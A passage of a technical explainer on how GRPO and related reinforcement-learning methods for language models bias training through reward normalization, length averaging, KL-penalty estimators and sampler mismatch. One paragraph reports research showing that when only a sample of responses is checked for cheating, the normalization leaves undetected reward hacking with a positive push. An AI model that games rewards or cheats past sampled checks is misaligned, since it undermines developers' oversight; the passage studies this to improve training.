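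Larger changes in weighting have clearer effects. Wang and colleagues worry that GRPO amplifies lucky guesses. A single right answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, even if the model guessed on a four-option question. Their alternative gives every right answer the same advantage and scales the wrong answers' penalties so that the group's advantages still sum to zero. In large groups, this method performs gradient ascent on −log(1 − p), which favours easy prompts. It raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.2% to 36.6%. Scores rose by about 6 points on two multiple-choice tests but fell by 3 points on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers.

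Decugis and colleagues studied the opposite emphasis in models that fix software bugs. They measured the chance of failing all k attempts, which falls roughly as k^(−b). Before reinforcement learning, b was 0.39, so the chance of failing all 100 attempts was about a sixth of the chance of failing a single attempt. Dr. GRPO improved partly solved problems most, which lowered b to 0.34 and made extra attempts less useful. A method that targets log p gave 0.37, and one that multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantage by 1 − p kept b at 0.39. Putting more emphasis on hard problems doesn't always help, because they supply few right answers to learn from. On a competitive programming benchmark, the methods that did best with 100 attempts put the most gradient on problems with success rates of 25% to 40%.

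### How a tiny bonus becomes a full-size signal

With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation σ depends only on the success rate p, so the large-group update is the gradient of a function of p. If rewards take three or more values, two policies can have the same average reward J but different values of σ. The update ∇J/σ then generally fails the symmetry test, so it has no effective objective.

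Suppose designers add a bonus of 0.01 for brief answers. If all eight answers to a prompt are right and four are brief, the rewards are 1.01 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are +1 and −1. A group with four right answers, four wrong ones and no bonus has the same advantages. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be ±0.005 in the all-right group and ±0.5 in the mixed one.

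In a group with both correct and incorrect answers, the brevity bonus adds only about 0.02 to an answer's advantage. The designers' 100-to-1 ratio between correctness and brevity therefore holds when the model solves a prompt half the time, but disappears once the model always solves it.

The same thing happens when every answer is wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this for language-model agents that rarely succeed and receive small extra rewards for predictions along the way, and its title calls the result a collapse of training. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), that paper found that removing the division or discarding all-failed groups can prevent the collapse. A filter that discards only groups with identical total rewards would miss all-failed groups whose totals differ because of the extra rewards.

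Dividing by the group's standard deviation can reverse which behaviour training favours. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) analyses models that can attempt an answer or take a safer option, such as declining. Suppose a successful attempt gets a reward of 1, a failed attempt gets 0 and declining gets 0.9. If attempts succeed 80% of the time, declining is better on average. In a group with one attempt and seven refusals, the attempt's average advantage is −0.09 without the division. With the division, a success has an advantage of +2.65 and a failure −2.65, because the division removes the difference in size between gaining 0.1 and losing 0.9 relative to declining. The average becomes +1.59, so training makes attempts more likely. While attempts are rare, the model learns to attempt whenever it would succeed more than half the time, although attempting has the higher expected reward only when it would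 succeed more than 90% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation also limits the effect of large penalties. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) considers developers who check only a random sample of responses for cheating and enlarge each penalty to compensate. Without the division, this would give the same average update as checking every response. But the division keeps a single response's advantage from falling below −(G − 1)/√G, or −2.47 for a group of eight, however large the penalty. (The magnitude is slightly smaller than √7 because the standard deviation here uses G − 1 in its denominator.) When one response receives a large penalty, the others, including undetected cheating, all receive nearly the same positive advantage. In a group with four cheating responses and four failures, the expected push on cheating was −0.468 with full checking, +0.468 with no checking and +0.016 with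 enlarged penalties on a sample.

### Several rewards at once

Developers often add several rewards before normalizing. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reward that varies most then dominates the advantage. For example, if two independent rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98.

They trained a Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and one for readability. It learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. An AI judge then compared each model's translations with those of the untrained model:

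| | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Ichihara and colleagues describe this as a vulnerability of GRPO, but GRPO succeeded at the stated objective. It got the highest total of the two rewards, 1.50, compared with 1.35 for MO-GRPO. The fault lay in adding two scores that did not capture translation quality. Dividing the total by one number cannot change the balance between rewards within a group, which is why Dr. GRPO had the same problem. MO-GRPO works better here because it changes the objective. It would be a poor choice for the brevity bonus because, however small the bonus, brevity would have as much influence as correctness in every mixed group.

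The division does lose some information, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose two responses can each earn two rewards, each worth 1. GRPO assigns them the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and adds the results, which gives ±1.41 when one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. It applies the designers' weights after normalization, so a bonus with a small weight can remain small.

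Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division did not help, and the model failed to follow the format. A likely reason is that the format reward has a much smaller range than the correctness reward, so the model learns format mainly from groups whose responses are equally correct and differ only in format. The division amplifies the signal from those groups, just as it amplifies an unwanted style bonus.

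### Biases from using the group as its own baseline

When each reward depends only on its own response, subtracting the group's mean reward just multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. This happens because the mean includes the reward of the response being scored. The factor is the same for every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) reports a bias that depends on prompt difficulty. It considers only mixed groups, since unanimous ones produce no update. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight is 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and right answers seem to earn too little credit. The paper acknowledges that the baseline is unbiased over all groups. Because unanimous groups contribute zero, Dr. GRPO's average update over all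 groups of eight is still exactly 7/8 of ∇p for every prompt. The paper's correction gives more weight to hard prompts and improved scores on five maths benchmarks. This result supports a different weighting, but it does not show that the original gradient was wrong.

Discarding unanimous groups can change the objective if the code resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. This divides the prompt's average update by the chance of a mixed group, which is 57% at a success rate of 10% and 8% at 1%, so hard prompts gain weight. If the code fills the batch with other prompts instead, the prompts' relative weights stay the same.

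Subtracting the group's mean biases the objective when a response's reward depends on the other responses. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained models to produce random outcomes with specified probabilities. They reward a response if its outcome is too rare among the others and penalize it if the outcome is too common. Subtracting the mean adds a term of weight 1/G that favours repeated outcomes. For a coin that should land heads 75% of the time, their formula puts the optimum at 87.5% for groups of 4, 79.2% for groups of 8 and 75.4% for groups of 64.

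These figures assume that GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) finds the same optima for groups of 4 and 8 when a diversity bonus keeps two answers in use. It calculates that dividing by the standard deviation moves these optima to 68.6% and 71.3%, respectively. Trained 9-billion-parameter models settled at 69.5% and 71.7%, within a percentage point of the calculated values.

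Giving the whole group a single score does not avoid the problem, because all advantages are zero when every response receives the same score. Arabi and colleagues tried splitting 256 responses into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This rewards a small expected distance between the observed frequencies and the target, which a model can achieve with the wrong probabilities. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, a model that always answers tails is off by 0.5 percentage points, while a perfect sampler is off by 0.73 points on average. Training with these scores did not reduce the model's error.

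### Advantages that do not sum to zero

GRPO and Dr. GRPO produce advantages that sum to zero within each group, but some variants deliberately give successes or failures more influence. Decugis and colleagues divide Dr. GRPO's negative advantages by a constant δ. With δ = 0.5, failures count double, and in large groups the objective becomes p + p²/2, which still increases with the success rate p.

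The larger effect comes from tokens the model never sampled. Lowering the probability of one token raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, and raising it does the reverse. These side effects cancel when the advantages sum to zero. If four right answers have advantages of +0.5 and four wrong ones have −1, the sum is −2, which leaves a small upward push on every unsampled token. Under plain gradient ascent, a token with a probability of one in a million would barely move. But Adam rescales each weight's step, so tiny, consistent gradients can produce steps as large as those from sampled tokens.

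In experiments by Decugis and colleagues, giving successes extra weight made entropy collapse, while giving failures extra weight raised entropy. Too much weight on failures also kept smaller models from learning. The best settings were δ = 0.3 to 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Decugis and colleagues recommend starting with balanced advantages and giving failures more weight only if entropy collapses.

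Wang and colleagues also found that balancing the advantages of right and wrong answers improved accuracy. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 35.1% when right and wrong answers had advantages of equal size, regardless of how many there were of each. Rescaling the wrong answers' advantages so that all the advantages summed to zero raised the average to 36.6%, although this also changed how much weight easy and hard prompts received.

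## Does dividing by response length encourage long wrong answers?

GRPO's original formula also divides each response's contribution by its length, because the code averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over the responses. Each token in a response with advantage A and L tokens therefore gets a weight proportional to A/L. A 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a 100-token wrong answer does. Similarly, a 100-token right answer gets ten times as much encouragement per token as a 1,000-token right answer.

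### A hidden reward for length

The length of a finished response, like its score, does not depend on the weights, so dividing by it has the same effect on the expected update as changing the reward. Suppose a model solves a prompt half the time. Ignoring the division by the standard deviation, a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, whatever their lengths. Dividing by length changes these to +0.005 and −0.005 for 100-token answers, and to +0.0005 and −0.0005 for 1,000-token answers.

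A weight that affects only how often wrong answers are long has no influence on the success rate, so its true gradient is zero. The GRPO update still moves it towards long wrong answers, because −0.0005 is a smaller penalty than −0.005. The update also moves a weight that affects only the length of right answers towards short ones.

The pull towards short right answers and the pull towards long wrong ones cancel if a single weight controls the length of all answers and right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths. The two pulls are then equally strong on average, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The bias requires some link between length and correctness. A language model can learn one because each token depends on the text so far, and an answer that is going wrong often looks different from one that is going right.

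The update generally has no effective objective. It is proportional to ∇E[R/L] − p∇E[1/L], where R is the reward, L is the response length, and p is the success rate. Because p changes with the weights, the update usually fails the symmetry test.

### Three ways to average the same group

Two alternatives avoid dividing each response by its own length. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, averages over the tokens of all responses together. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant such as the maximum response length.

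Consider a group with two right answers of 100 and 300 tokens and two wrong ones of 100 and 1,000 tokens. To isolate the effect of the averaging, give all of them advantages of +1 or −1. The table shows the resulting weight on each token, in ten-thousandths:

| Response | Average within each response | Average over all tokens | Division by a constant of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +25 | +6.7 | +2.5 |
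| Right, 300 tokens | +8.3 | +6.7 | +2.5 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −25 | −6.7 | −2.5 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −2.5 | −6.7 | −2.5 |

Only dividing by a constant gives the policy gradient in expectation, up to a fixed scale. Token averaging comes close, but its scale depends on the response lengths. If the long wrong answer had stopped at 100 tokens, the group would have 600 tokens instead of 1,500, and every weight would be 2.5 times as large. In a batch of 2,000 responses, one response's length barely changes the total token count, so this bias nearly disappears.

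*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does, reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier. A long response contributes many more terms to the sum than a short one, so a few long responses can dominate an update.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, reaches the opposite conclusion from Liu, Chen and colleagues. It attributes rambling to token averaging, because long responses dominate the batch. Long responses do carry more weight, and the 1,000-token answer in the example supplies two thirds of the total. But that answer is wrong, so its weight goes towards making it less likely. Token averaging encourages long answers mainly when they are right, and the stated objective favours those too.

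### Words that every response shares

Suppose all four responses in the example begin with the same word. Adding up each column gives the net push on that word, which is +5.8 with averaging inside each response and zero with the other two methods. Fontana and colleagues prove that, in general, the push on a shared opening is the sum of the responses' weighted advantages. If every response in the group shares the opening, this sum is zero when the weights are equal, but generally not when they differ. In the example, averaging inside each response makes the word more likely even though it opens both right and wrong answers.

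Part of this effect is only noise, although Fontana and colleagues call it a systematic bias. If the opening predicts neither the length nor the correctness of what follows, the pushes average out over many groups, as they do with a badly chosen baseline.

A lasting bias can arise when different openings lead to responses of different lengths. Suppose two openings each lead to a right answer half the time. Right answers take 100 tokens and wrong ones 200 after the first opening, compared with 1,000 and 2,000 after the second. The average weight is 0.25 × (1/100 − 1/200) = 0.00125 for the first opening and 0.000125 for the second. Training therefore favours the first opening, although both succeed equally often.

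### Why did DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grow?

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO directly from a base model, which had learned only to predict text. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that the length bias may also have contributed to the growth. They found that the base model already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" when answering maths questions. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often than the base model, but this did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

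Researchers tested the bias by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced substantially shorter wrong answers without a loss of accuracy. It also limited the growth in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra maths pretraining.

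This is good evidence that GRPO's normalization can lengthen wrong answers without improving accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. It also doesn't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length came from the bias, since the experiments used much smaller models.

Other teams had seen responses grow under PPO, whose formula does not divide by length. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and judged that all five nevertheless normalized the loss by response length. Two of the five came from the teams that had reported the growth, so their results are not clear evidence against the explanation. The mismatch predates GRPO, and Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining,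 where every training sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

Defaults may have changed since that March 2025 survey. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes token averaging as the default in verl, a widely used training library. Papers still call averaging within each response "standard GRPO". An auditor therefore can't tell from the algorithm's name which average a training run used, and needs the configuration and the code version.

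### The bias outside GRPO

If dividing by length causes the problem, other algorithms that divide by length should have it too. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on number puzzles by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own answers. This method raises the probability of right answers and lowers that of wrong ones, without GRPO's advantages. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, as they did under GRPO. When the method used only right answers, the lengths of right and wrong answers stayed similar.

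Samineni and colleagues attribute the long wrong answers to the division by length combined with equal credit for every token. Equal credit alone does not bias the expected update when γ = 1, so the division is the more likely cause, but they did not compare against a version without it. Another possible explanation is that wrong answers became rarer during training, and the remaining ones came from harder problems that need longer attempts.

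Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found long wrong answers under GRPO and under DRPO, a method that also averages inside each response but does not use GRPO's advantages. DRPO deliberately favours short right answers, which may explain part of the gap in length between right and wrong answers. The effect appeared in a 1.7-billion-parameter base model but not in a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. The weights become more unequal as response lengths vary more, and the standard deviation of lengths for the same prompt was 110% of the mean in the base model, compared with 45% in the other model.

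The same division can also shorten responses. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) is a GRPO variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, explain that its clipping removes more wrong answers than right ones. The pull towards short right answers then outweighs the pull towards long wrong ones. They multiplied each response's contribution by its length to cancel the division, with these results:

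| | Average length | Accuracy on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, GSPO | 2,611 | 37.3% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, division cancelled | 3,940 | 41.3% |
| 30-billion-parameter model, GSPO | 6,757 | 68.0% |
| 30-billion-parameter model, division cancelled | 11,014 | 80.0% |

Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias "not very significant" in GRPO itself because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, which is consistent with the cancellation described above.

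In some tasks, a shorter output can itself be a failure. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a vision model whose output gets longer as it reports more objects in an image. Early in training, shorter outputs were more likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model towards reporting fewer objects. The developers divided by Dr. GRPO's constant instead.

### Where the division explains less

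Some changes in response length that researchers attribute to dividing by length may have other causes. In *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on geometry problems of varying difficulty. Training only on hard problems made responses much longer and barely improved accuracy, while training only on easy ones shortened responses and improved accuracy. They argue that hard problems produce more wrong answers, and that dividing by length encourages long wrong answers.

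But a larger share of wrong answers is not enough to explain the growth, because a group's advantages still sum to zero. Longer reasoning may also have earned more reward on hard problems, or right and wrong answers may have differed more in length.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in separate runs, using only right answers or only wrong ones. The model trained on wrong answers depended more on long outputs. Capping outputs at 8,192 tokens lowered its AIME 2024 score by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the model trained on right answers. Without division by response length, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points, so most of the gap remained. These losses measure length only indirectly, but they suggest that learning from wrong answers can favour long outputs for reasons other than the division.

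### Does token averaging have a bias of its own?

When wrong answers are longer than right ones, token averaging gives them more total weight. In the worked group, the right answers have a total weight of +0.27 and the wrong ones −0.73. Averaging within each response instead gives +0.5 and −0.5. Huang and colleagues call this imbalance a bias of token averaging.

The imbalance between right and wrong answers is not a departure from the stated objective, because dividing by a constant gives the same ratio of right to wrong and follows the exact policy gradient. But an exact gradient can still be noisy, so a more balanced update may train better.

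Huang and colleagues propose averaging over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, and then weighting the two averages by the number of responses in each set. In the worked group, this restores totals of +0.5 and −0.5 while treating all tokens in right answers alike and all tokens in wrong answers alike. They compared the three methods on two models and two sets of maths problems. The table shows accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks:

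| | Within each response | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, first set | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter model, second set | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model, first set | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model, second set | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Token averaging finished last in three of the four cases, although its best scores during training were competitive. Huang and colleagues suggest that token averaging works better when response lengths vary widely, and that averaging within each response works better when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. The differences are modest, but they show that removing a bias does not always raise accuracy.

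They also report that the loss under token averaging stayed far above zero, which they take as evidence of bias. Fontana and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. If all tokens have equal weight, the loss at the start of a batch depends only on whether right or wrong answers are longer. In the worked group, it is +0.47. An exact policy gradient would also produce a positive loss whenever wrong answers are longer.

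### When longer reasoning is a real gain

A model that notices a mistake and starts again will sometimes recover and sometimes write a long wrong answer. Training on the exact gradient can therefore lengthen wrong answers as a side effect of reinforcing this useful behavior. In the experiments with Dr. GRPO, responses also grew while the reward was rising.

Whether extra length helps depends on the problem. Xiao and colleagues compared a vision-language model with a version that other researchers had trained to reason at length. On easy geometry problems, the reasoning version used 623 tokens instead of 318 and was less accurate (69.5% against 72.7%). On hard ones, it used 835 tokens instead of 412 and was more accurate (10.2% against 5.5%). The two models differ in more than length, so this comparison is only suggestive. When Xiao and colleagues added rewards for longer or shorter correct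 answers, length changed a great deal but accuracy changed only a little.

Nohara and colleagues studied the question more systematically by training models with length penalties of different strengths. In many of their tests, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% without a penalty, when its responses exceeded 12,000 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025, its accuracy rose with length across the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

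As responses grew longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, even where the accuracy of single answers fell. The longer responses also made individual answers vary more. A developer who samples many answers and uses the most common one could therefore benefit from a response length that makes single answers less accurate.

The 12,000-token responses came from a run that averaged over all tokens, so removing the division inside each response did not stop the model from writing longer answers than were useful. Nohara and colleagues needed an explicit penalty on length, which changes the reward rather than correcting the optimizer.

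## Do the KL penalty and reused samples do what their formulas say?

Many developers also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, which is usually a copy of the same model from before reinforcement learning. This KL penalty is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities and to stop it from exploiting errors in a reward model. The stated objective becomes

J = E[R] − β KL(π‖ref), where KL(π‖ref) = E[ log(π(y)/ref(y)) ]

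The averages are over responses y that the policy π generates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability.

Code cannot sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from samples. Two common estimators are

k1 = log(π/ref)

k3 = ref/π − 1 − log(ref/π)

Suppose there are two actions, to which the policy assigns probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the reference assigns (0.9, 0.1). Then k1 is −0.59 for the first action and 1.61 for the second, while k3 is 0.21 and 0.81. Both average 0.51, the true KL divergence, because k3 is k1 plus ref/π − 1, and that added term averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Many developers prefer k3 because it is less noisy and never negative.

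### An unbiased estimate with a biased gradient

GRPO puts k3 directly into the loss, the function that the training software differentiates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this gives the wrong gradient. For any estimator k, the product rule gives

∇E[k] = ∇Σ π(y) k(y) = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

The first term describes how the estimate changes for a fixed sample, and the second describes how the policy changes which samples appear. Automatic differentiation returns only the first because it treats the samples as fixed data.

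For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which is zero. A k1 penalty in the loss therefore adds noise without systematically pulling the policy towards the reference. For k3, the first term is the average of (1 − ref/π)∇log π, which equals the gradient of KL(ref‖π), the divergence with the two models reversed.

Subtracting k1 from the reward, as early PPO training of language models did, fixes its gradient. The code then multiplies k1 by ∇log π, which supplies the second term of the gradient. That term is the whole gradient for k1 but only part of it for k3, so subtracting k3 from the reward also gives a wrong gradient.

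In the two-action case, suppose each action has its own logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. The derivative of log π with respect to the first logit is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second. The table shows the expected gradient of the penalty in that logit, including a case where the reference almost never takes the second action:

| | Reference (0.9, 0.1) | Reference (0.999, 0.001) |
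|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.55 | −1.73 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| k1 in the reward | −0.55 | −1.73 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.15 | −1.23 |

A negative value means that raising the first logit reduces the penalty. When the second action becomes 100 times rarer under the reference, the true gradient triples, but the gradient of k3 in the loss barely changes. In this example, the k3 gradient is the difference between the two models' probabilities for the first action, so its size cannot exceed 0.5. A k3 penalty in the loss is therefore much weaker than the stated penalty against behaviour that is nearly impossible under the reference.

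Using k3 in the loss can change where training ends up. Suppose there are two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1, the reference policy takes the second 0.1% of the time, and β = 0.2. The stated objective is highest when the policy takes the second action 13% of the time, but training with k3 in the loss settles at 80%. The gap depends on β. At β = 0.1, the stated objective is highest at 96% and training with k3 settles at 90%, so k3 keeps the policy slightly closer to the reference than the stated objective would.

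Placing k3 in the reward can even push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy's probabilities for two actions have drifted to (0.01, 0.99), while the reference's are (0.9, 0.1). Sampling the first action gives a k3 penalty of about 85, because ref/π is 90. Training on this penalty makes the first action even rarer, although it is the more likely action under the reference.

A third estimator is half the square of log(π/ref). Unlike k3, it overestimates the divergence in the first example (0.73 instead of 0.51), but differentiating it gives exactly the right gradient.

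### From single tokens to whole responses

Language-model code usually computes the penalty for each token and sums them. Even if the gradient for each token is right, this leaves out how early tokens affect the penalty on later ones. For example, the policy and the reference might open with "First" or "Suppose" equally often, but differ greatly in what they write after "First". The full penalty would make "First" less likely, but the token-level penalty has zero gradient at the opening because the two models agree there.

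With k3 in the loss, the expected gradient at each token is the gradient of the reversed KL divergence, but the preceding text still comes from the policy instead of the reference. Tang and Munos point out that the sum of these gradients over tokens is not part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

Weighting k3 by the importance ratio π/π_old corrects the gradient for individual tokens. On a fresh sample the ratio equals 1, so the penalty's value does not change, but the ratio's gradient is ∇log π, and the product rule adds the missing term. In the first two-action example, the total is −0.40 − 0.15 = −0.55. DeepSeek used this correction to train DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released in 2025. The correction still leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

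### How much the error matters in practice

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems. With k1 in the loss, the model moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, as expected from a penalty that does nothing. However, k3 in the loss and the correct token-level gradient gave similar trade-offs between reward and divergence. The two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the model stays close to the reference, as it did here.

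The difference was clear when the models started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while putting k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths with either k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss. With k3 in the reward, performance collapsed partly or completely at every β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. Some runs with k1 in the loss also became unstable, probably because of the added noise. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, k1's average relative advantage was 6% on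 maths and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model.

These comparisons used the same β for both methods, but the same β does not make the two penalties equally strong. Training with weaker penalties generally scored higher in these experiments, so part of the advantage could come from the difference in strength. On a code-reasoning task, training without any penalty worked best. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a penalty works as stated, especially if the penalty is meant to keep the policy from exploiting a reward model.

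### When the samples come from another policy

The policy gradient formula also assumes that the samples come from the policy that training is updating, which may be false for two common reasons. To save time, developers often let sampling continue while the trainer updates the weights, so some samples come from older weights. They also use separate software for sampling and training, such as vLLM and FSDP, which can compute different probabilities from identical weights.

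For a sampled token, write q for its probability in the sampler, p_old for its probability in the trainer at the sampler's weights and p for its probability in the trainer now. The full importance ratio is

p / q = (p / p_old) × (p_old / q)

The first factor measures staleness, and the second measures the numerical mismatch. When PPO code calculates p_old with the trainer, as it often does, its importance ratio includes only the first factor.

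Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the sampler can give a token a probability of 1 when the trainer gives it 0. Typical differences are tiny. They arise because computers round each intermediate result, and the two programs add the same numbers in different orders. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a few of their sub-networks ("experts") for each token, because a small rounding difference can change which experts the model uses.

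Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how small differences between the trainer's and sampler's probabilities can build up. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer's probabilities for two tokens are (0.5, 0.5) and the sampler's are (0.6, 0.4). The expected update to the first logit is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of zero, which moves the trainer towards the sampler. They call this drift.

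If the sampler were fixed, the trainer would match its probabilities and stop changing, but the sampler regularly receives the trainer's new weights. If the sampler's rounding always multiplies the odds of the first token by 1.5, the sampler moves to 0.69 once the trainer reaches 0.6, and to 0.77 once the trainer reaches 0.69. The first token's probability keeps rising even though its reward is no higher than the other token's.

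Subtracting the group's mean reward weakens drift but does not remove it, because the expected advantage still depends on how the solution is going. It is positive partway through a promising solution, so training pulls the trainer towards the sampler, and negative after a mistake, so training pushes the trainer away from the sampler.

### Does the numerical mismatch cause training to collapse?

A collapse can have many causes, including a poor learning rate or a flawed reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical REINFORCE runs on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The training reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but rose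 to 0.753 with VeXact. The final AIME 2024 score was 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

Because only the sampler differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can cause a collapse. GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave similar results. The reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact but fell to nearly zero with vLLM when the trainer recalculated the old probabilities. Using vLLM's own probabilities instead prevented a complete collapse, but the reward still dropped to about 0.4.

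### Correcting whole responses or single tokens

In principle, weighting each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the trainer and the sampler removes the bias. This ratio is the product of the response's token ratios, so it varies enormously for long responses. Suppose the token ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. For responses of 1,000 tokens, the average squared weight is then about 12, and a batch of 512 responses carries as much information as roughly 42 equally weighted ones. For responses of 4,000 tokens, the average squared weight is about 22,000, and a few responses would dominate any batch of practical size.

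Most code therefore weights each token by its own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Qwen team, shows that this approximates the exact correction when the two policies are very close. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the whole response has a ratio of 2.70, so the exact gradient weights every token by 2.70, while token-level correction weights it by 1.01.

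Like PPO's surrogate, token-level correction adjusts the choice of the next token but not the chance of reaching the text before it. Research on off-policy actor-critic methods made a similar choice explicit in 2012, in what later work called the excursion objective:

J_exc = Σₛ d_q(s) V_π(s)

Here d_q(s) is how often the sampling policy visits state s, and V_π(s) is the value of following the new policy from there. The objective measures the value of brief excursions from the sampling policy's usual path. Suppose the sampling policy spends 90% of its time in state A and 10% in state B, while the new policy does the reverse. A change that raises the value of A by 1 and lowers the value of B by 2 raises the excursion objective by 0.7, but it lowers the new policy's average value by 1.7 over the states it visits itself.

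Token-level correction does not exactly optimize even the excursion objective, because the reward also depends on how the sampler continued each response. The original off-policy actor-critic method had a related gap, because its update left out how the policy's weights affect later action values.

*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives a group-based update without assuming any particular source of data. This offers another justification for training on old samples, but the uncorrected update is still not the gradient of expected reward.

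GSPO clips whole responses and stabilizes each response's ratio by normalizing for length (*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, 2025). Instead of the product of the token ratios, which is 2.70 in the 100-token example, it uses their geometric mean, which is 1.01. The mean is far less noisy, but the gradient is no longer unbiased.

### What truncating the correction costs

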